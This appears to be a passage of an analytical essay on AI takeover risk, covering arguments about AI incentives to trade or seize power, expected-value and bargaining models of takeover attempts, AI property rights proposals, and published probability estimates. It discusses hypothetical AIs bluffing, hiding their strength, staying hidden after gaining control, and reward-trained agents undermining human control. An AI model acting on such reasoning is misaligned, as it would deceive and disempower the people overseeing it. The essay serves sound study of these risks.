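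AIs in that position would gain little by seizing what people still had. If AIs already controlled 95% of a vastly larger economy, for example, taking the rest would make them only about 5% richer, and a war could easily destroy more than that. Erdil and Besiroglu also deny that AIs would form a single group with the same interests. An AI that runs a shipping firm may have more to fear from a rival AI than from its human customers. And if the AIs were strong enough to win a war, people would have strong reason to offer them a settlement first.

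Erdil conceded that AIs could probably win if they all coordinated against humanity, so his case depends on his being right about their incentives.

Patel's main counterexample was the East India Company, which came to India to trade, allied itself with some Indian kingdoms against others, and slowly took over the subcontinent. The example counts against Erdil and Besiroglu's argument because the two sides were not unified classes there either. European powers fought one another for Indian trade throughout, and Indian rulers still lost their independence. But the Company needed Indian labour and taxes, so it had a reason to keep people alive that AIs with robots might lack.

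Patel also objected that a peaceful surrender is still a takeover, because people who hand over nearly everything to avoid a war they would lose have lost control. Matthew Barnett would answer that this need not be very bad. He has argued that AIs which lawfully earn most of the world's wealth are much less worrying than AIs which take it by force, and he doesn't think human control is valuable enough in itself for its loss alone to make the outcome very bad. This dispute is about values, so evidence about AI behaviour wouldn't settle it.

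The argument also depends on how fast AI improves. AIs that became superhuman within months inside one company would have no property or contracts to lose. Speaking to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, still considered such an intelligence explosion unlikely in the next few years. He and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also disagreed about how AIs that vastly outnumbered people would treat them, and about how much it matters that today's AIs are mostly nice.

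### When an attempt would pay

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* helps to show what the two sides disagree about. He asks when a rational AI would try to take over. It would have to be able to plan, and it would have to care about outcomes far enough in the future. An AI that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. Its incentives would also have to favour the attempt. If *p* is the chance of success, the AI gains by trying only if:

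*p* × (value of success) + (1 − *p*) × (value of failure) > value of its best peaceful option

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If trade is worth 90, an attempt is better than trade only if *p*, the probability of success, exceeds 0.9. If trade is worth only 20, the threshold falls to 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

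Failure could be much worse than 0, since people might destroy the AI or retrain it to oppose its old goals. If failure is worth −100 and trade is still worth 20, *p* must exceed 0.6. Carlsmith adds that an AI may dislike what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. If that dislike takes 30 points off both success and failure in the original example, *p* must exceed 0.5.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk is convincing in large part because it assumes that *p* is close to 1. An AI that could win easily in many different ways would hardly need to consider failure, and if developers blocked one route, it could take another. Even a trade worth 90 would then not be enough. For weaker AIs, every term in the inequality matters, so developers have more ways to make an attempt unattractive. Developers could also use these weaker AIs to help make stronger ones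 safe.

Erdil and Besiroglu in effect put the value of trade high. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* puts it very close to zero, because they expect AIs to share almost none of our values and doubt that people could credibly commit in advance to sharing the future with them. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxy with something people consider worthless would get little of what it wanted peacefully, however rich it became on Earth.

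The inequality can also account for the claim that AIs are not one class. If several AIs must act together, each gets only a share of the winnings, and *p* depends on whether the others join in or report the plot.

### Why bargaining can fail

AI and humanity may fail to reach a deal even if it would leave both better off than a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein examined this problem in his 2024 paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a standard model from the study of war between states.

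Suppose people and AIs are dividing something worth 100. The AIs would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. The AIs expect 50 from a war (60 minus 10), while people expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any deal that gives the AIs between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Because fighting leaves less to divide, such a range always exists in this simple model, and Erdil expects a settlement for the same reason.

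Bad information can prevent a deal. If people think the AIs have only a 0.3 chance of winning, they will offer at most 40, and the AIs will refuse. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and its reasoning is hard to interpret. AIs would also have a reason to bluff, so people could not simply ask them how strong they were.

The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning is 0.3 today but will be 0.9 next year. If people wait, the AIs can demand at least 80 next year, leaving people with 20 at most. If people fight now, they can expect 60. Rather than fight now, both sides would prefer that the AIs promise to settle for 30 permanently, but nothing would make the AIs keep that promise once they were stronger. Rapid progress therefore makes peace harder even if neither side hates the other. It gives people a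 reason to strike first, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to hide their strength.

### Property rights for AI

Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that people and misaligned AIs would by default face a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. For people, attacking would mean shutting the AIs down or retraining them. The numbers below are illustrative, with the payoff to people first.

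| | AIs hold back | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| People hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AIs hold back, and 1 instead of 0 if the AIs attack. The AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who wrong them, as companies can. Suppose trade raises the payoff from mutual peace to 5 each. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, so neither side would attack a partner it expected to stay peaceful. Either would still attack if it expected the other to, so the two sides still need trust. Salib and Goldstein hope that many small deals would build it, because cheating on one would gain little and put all the later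 ones at risk. They think a right not to be harmed would help much less on its own, because it gives the two sides nothing to exchange.

Barnett has similarly proposed giving AIs the legal freedom to earn and own things for themselves. An AI with unintended goals could then pursue them lawfully. Without that freedom, its only choices may be to obey or rebel.

The main objection to both proposals is that they may work only as long as AIs need people. A stronger party may gain more by taking what a weaker one has than by trading with it, even though economists can show that both gain from trade when one is better at everything. A superintelligence might get very little from human labour and a lot from the land and energy that people use. Salib and Goldstein write mainly about AI of roughly human ability, and their case is stronger there. A defender of trade could reply that AIs would want to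 protect property in general, since an AI that helped to rob people might be the next to lose its own. That gives people some protection, but AIs might agree to respect only one another's property.

Property rights also let AIs build up wealth, which can raise their chance of winning a conflict. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AIs and a failed one is worth 0. Suppose also that rights raise the value of peace from 20 to 60, while the added wealth raises the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of an attempt then rises from 30 to 70, so it exceeds the value of peace both before and after the reform. Rights would make people safer only if they raised the value of peace faster than the expected value of an attempt.

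## How likely people think a takeover is, and why they differ

In April 2023 Christiano published an unusually complete set of probabilities in a short post about his views on "doom". People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he thought the question had many versions with different answers. All the numbers come from one person on one day, so the differences between them don't reflect disagreement.

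### How Christiano's 2023 numbers fit together

He gave a 15% chance that AI systems built by people would take over, counting anything that happened before human mental work was basically obsolete. He gave another 7% chance that those systems wouldn't take over but would build smarter AI that eventually did, for a total of 22%.

He estimated an 11% chance that a takeover would kill most humans, half of his 22% estimate for a takeover. By "most" he meant more than half of humanity, not necessarily everyone. He thought people might survive the other takeovers mainly because the AIs cared about them a little. He added a 9% chance that most humans would die from something else, such as a more destructive war, for a total of 20% within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

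His largest number was 46%, the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within those ten years. Slightly less than half of that is the 22% for takeover, which already includes the 11%. The rest is the 9% for mass death from other causes and 15% for other failures, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia.

Christiano warned readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might give 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything in between. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

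Christiano also assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. In the comments on the post, he said the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried, though he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation. One commenter thought disaster was at least 95% likely unless society changed course or intervened effectively. Christiano replied that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that he had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether it would be hard to fix.

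### Christiano's estimates in 2026

When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano put the chance of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, all things considered. In 2023 he had given the same 15% to the whole period before human mental work became obsolete.

The estimates he gave in November sound much higher, but they come with different conditions. He told Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be well above 10% if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them.

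The figure near 50% comes from Christiano's first Hinton Lecture. Wells reports him saying that a takeover within three years would be "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as rapidly as possible. Wilkins (2026) quotes this condition more fully in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, where Christiano imagines people building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". So 50% is not his overall estimate. He hoped governments would slow development and lower the true figure, but he called the risk "exceptionally high" even then.

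Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and Patel describes this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. This is a forecast of what AI could do, not of whether it would take over. But if a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, and the takeover risk at full speed is more than 10%, then he must think that superintelligence built in that year would have at least a 30% chance of taking over before the year ended.

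Wilkins also attributes to him a figure of "maybe 20 percent" for misaligned AI preventing people from living normally within a year. That includes people who are killed or enslaved, but also people who suffer collateral damage, so it can be higher than his estimate for takeover.

His one-year estimate may not have risen from 4% to 10% in two months, because "more like 10% than 1%" is a rough statement that would also fit 4%. Measured as a ratio, 4% is closer to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of 4). His comments about events are better evidence that he had become more worried. Wells quotes him calling the last three to six months "extremely alarming" to people who follow the field closely.

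His main reason is that AI is increasingly automating the research that improves it. In September he noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess was several months to several years. He thought that within six months of full automation, algorithms might improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also worried that developers train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control. He thought recent incidents had shown that this risk was more than theoretical.

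By November he had new evidence about the speed of AI progress. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, as well as findings from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Patel sums up those findings as AI progress having doubled.

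Weak security makes the risk harder to reduce. If a company slowed down for safety, somebody could steal its models or methods and race ahead. Constantin reports him saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing the security could take six to twelve months, and he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until then. He admits that few people share this view.

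Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, the picture Christiano gives is remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016. Christiano's timelines have shortened. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy. Three years later, he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down.

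### Other people's estimates

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, put his own at about 33%. Yudkowsky's figure was Alexander's impression of his view. The list didn't specify a single event or deadline for all the estimates, so some of the people on it may have been answering different questions.

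Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI prefer a conditional statement to a probability. They wrote in 2025 that human extinction is the "expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They evidently still stood by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2026, when they gave away 1,000 copies to mark a year since its publication.

Two researchers who have worked at leading AI companies gave estimates that autumn. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a warning by Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute who had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) and called for a pause in AI development. The essay *Against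 If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a much lower estimate, 2.6%. The estimates of Shulman and the philosopher Toby Ord, who assessed a range of threats to humanity in *The Precipice*, fall in between.

| Who and when | Event | Time horizon | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 100 years | Allows for efforts to prevent it | 10% |
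| Shulman, 2023 | AI takeover | None given | None given | One in four or five, up from about 10% in the 2000s |
| Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, 2025 | Extinction | None given | People build superintelligence with anything like present methods | "Expected outcome", no number |
| *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None given | None given | 2.6% |
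| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None given | More than 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No date, but the next two to ten years decide it | None given | About 50% |

The 2.6% comes from multiplying five probabilities. The essay gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them, and a 30% chance that further research fails too. It then gives a 40% chance that people don't shut the AI down after seeing it try something dangerous, and an 80% chance that the AI is capable of killing or disempowering everyone. As with Carlsmith's premises, one failure makes the next more likely, because if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably a hard problem. If the chance that further research fails were 60% instead of 30%, and the chance that people don't shut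 the AI down were 60% instead of 40%, the total would triple to 7.8%.

The table leaves out Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett because they argue about speed and incentives but give no probability of takeover. In April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that they didn't expect full automation of work until about 2045 or later. In 2026 Erdil doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen in the next few years, which is a weaker claim, since someone could agree with it and still expect full automation in the 2030s.

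### What groups of forecasters and researchers think

The largest formal attempt to compare forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could earn money for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left alive) by 2100, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer together.

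The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have had less reason to fear AI this century, though a wrong forecast about mathematics doesn't prove that the same person's forecast about extinction was wrong.

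In 2024 the institute reported a smaller study that tried to find the source of the disagreement. Of its 22 participants, half were concerned about AI and half were sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much during the study. But when the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and included a collapse in population or very low wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was apparently about how soon AI could do severe damage and how bad the damage would be.

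Surveys of AI researchers reach more people, but each respondent gives the questions less thought. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the higher estimate must come from either chance differences between the two samples or the wording of the questions.

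In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This doesn't show how likely they think a takeover is, because somebody could want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks and consider a takeover very unlikely.

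### Why the numbers differ

Some estimates differ because people are predicting different events. Christiano's 2023 figures range from 7% to 46% depending on the event. Even the word "takeover" can refer to different moments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the point after which human decisions no longer matter, the point at which AIs are visibly in charge, and everyone's death. In Shulman's scenario, the first comes well before the second because AIs that control the servers would have reason to stay hidden. A forecaster could therefore think humans are likely to lose control by 2028 but unlikely to have noticed by then.

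The time horizon also matters, even over short periods. A steady risk of 4% a year would reach about 11.5% after three years. Christiano's September figure for three years was 15%, so he must have expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first, at about 6% each. Ord's 10% covers a century. Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers a decade and counts only outcomes in which everyone dies, so it is much more alarming than Ord's.

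People also make different assumptions about how hard others will try to prevent a takeover. In 2023, changing this assumption alone moved Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover by AI that people built from 15% to 50%. MIRI's statement assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with methods similar to today's. Yudkowsky could think extinction almost certain in that case and still give a lower overall probability if he thought governments might ban the technology first.

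Beliefs about how fast AI will improve may be the largest cause of disagreement about the risk of a takeover in the next few years. Suppose a sceptic agreed with Christiano that superintelligence would have a 30% chance of taking over within the year, but gave only a 1% chance that anyone would build it in that time. The sceptic's estimate for the year would be 0.3%, less than a thirtieth of Christiano's 10%. People who disagree only about speed should converge as they see how fast AI improves. In November 2026 Mowshowitz thought there was a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research would arrive in 2027, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought it was more likely than that.

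The speed of AI development also affects how dangerous superintelligence would be once it existed. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find faults in one generation of AI before they build the next. Developers could do this over ten years, but they might get only one or two chances in an intelligence explosion that lasted six months.

The hardest disagreements to resolve are about what to believe before looking at the evidence. Many sceptics start from the fact that almost nothing threatens to disempower all of humanity, so they want a strong argument before they give a particular technology more than a tiny chance of doing it. MIRI starts from the thought that people control the world because they are more capable than other animals, so building something more capable than people should endanger that control unless somebody can explain why it wouldn't. Each side thinks the other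 has to prove its case. Irving arrives at about 50%, partly because several of the most fundamental debates remain unresolved. But unresolved debates don't by themselves support 50%, because somebody who knew nothing else could just as well consider three outcomes (everyone dies, AIs take over and spare people, or people stay in control) and give each a third.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

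The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from physics. Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers or a theory that predicts them, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the estimates are feelings expressed as numbers.

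A good forecasting record doesn't solve this problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated disasters, when the true chance of each is 0.1%. About 300 of them would have to not happen before anyone had good reason to doubt the 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that people who are worried about AI are more likely to work on its risks, which biases surveys of experts. They think governments should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

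Some evidence suggests that people's estimates of the risk are imprecise. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in 20 years, and also as putting "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The two statements are worded differently, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold gap. Christiano and Irving both say their own figures are not precise.

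The usual reply is that governments can't avoid making a judgment about the risk. One that does nothing is acting as if the risk were small, and stating a number at least lets others see and challenge that assumption. Words are no more reliable than numbers, and the same word can cover very different estimates. Christiano opened his lecture by calling the risk of takeover "high", which could have meant 10% or 90% until he mentioned a coin flip and the condition attached to it. Irving adds that waiting for better numbers is also a decision, because these debates will probably remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

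I think the reply answers the claim that the numbers are meaningless, but only partly answers the claim that they can't guide policy. Some decisions don't depend on which estimate is right. If AI companies can stop unsophisticated thieves from stealing their most powerful models, they should do so whether the chance of takeover is 2.6% or 50%. The case for Irving's pause does depend on the estimate, because pausing would be very expensive. A pause looks obviously worthwhile at 50%, but is much harder to justify at the superforecasters' 0.38% over most of a century, and no track record can show which figure is closer to the truth.
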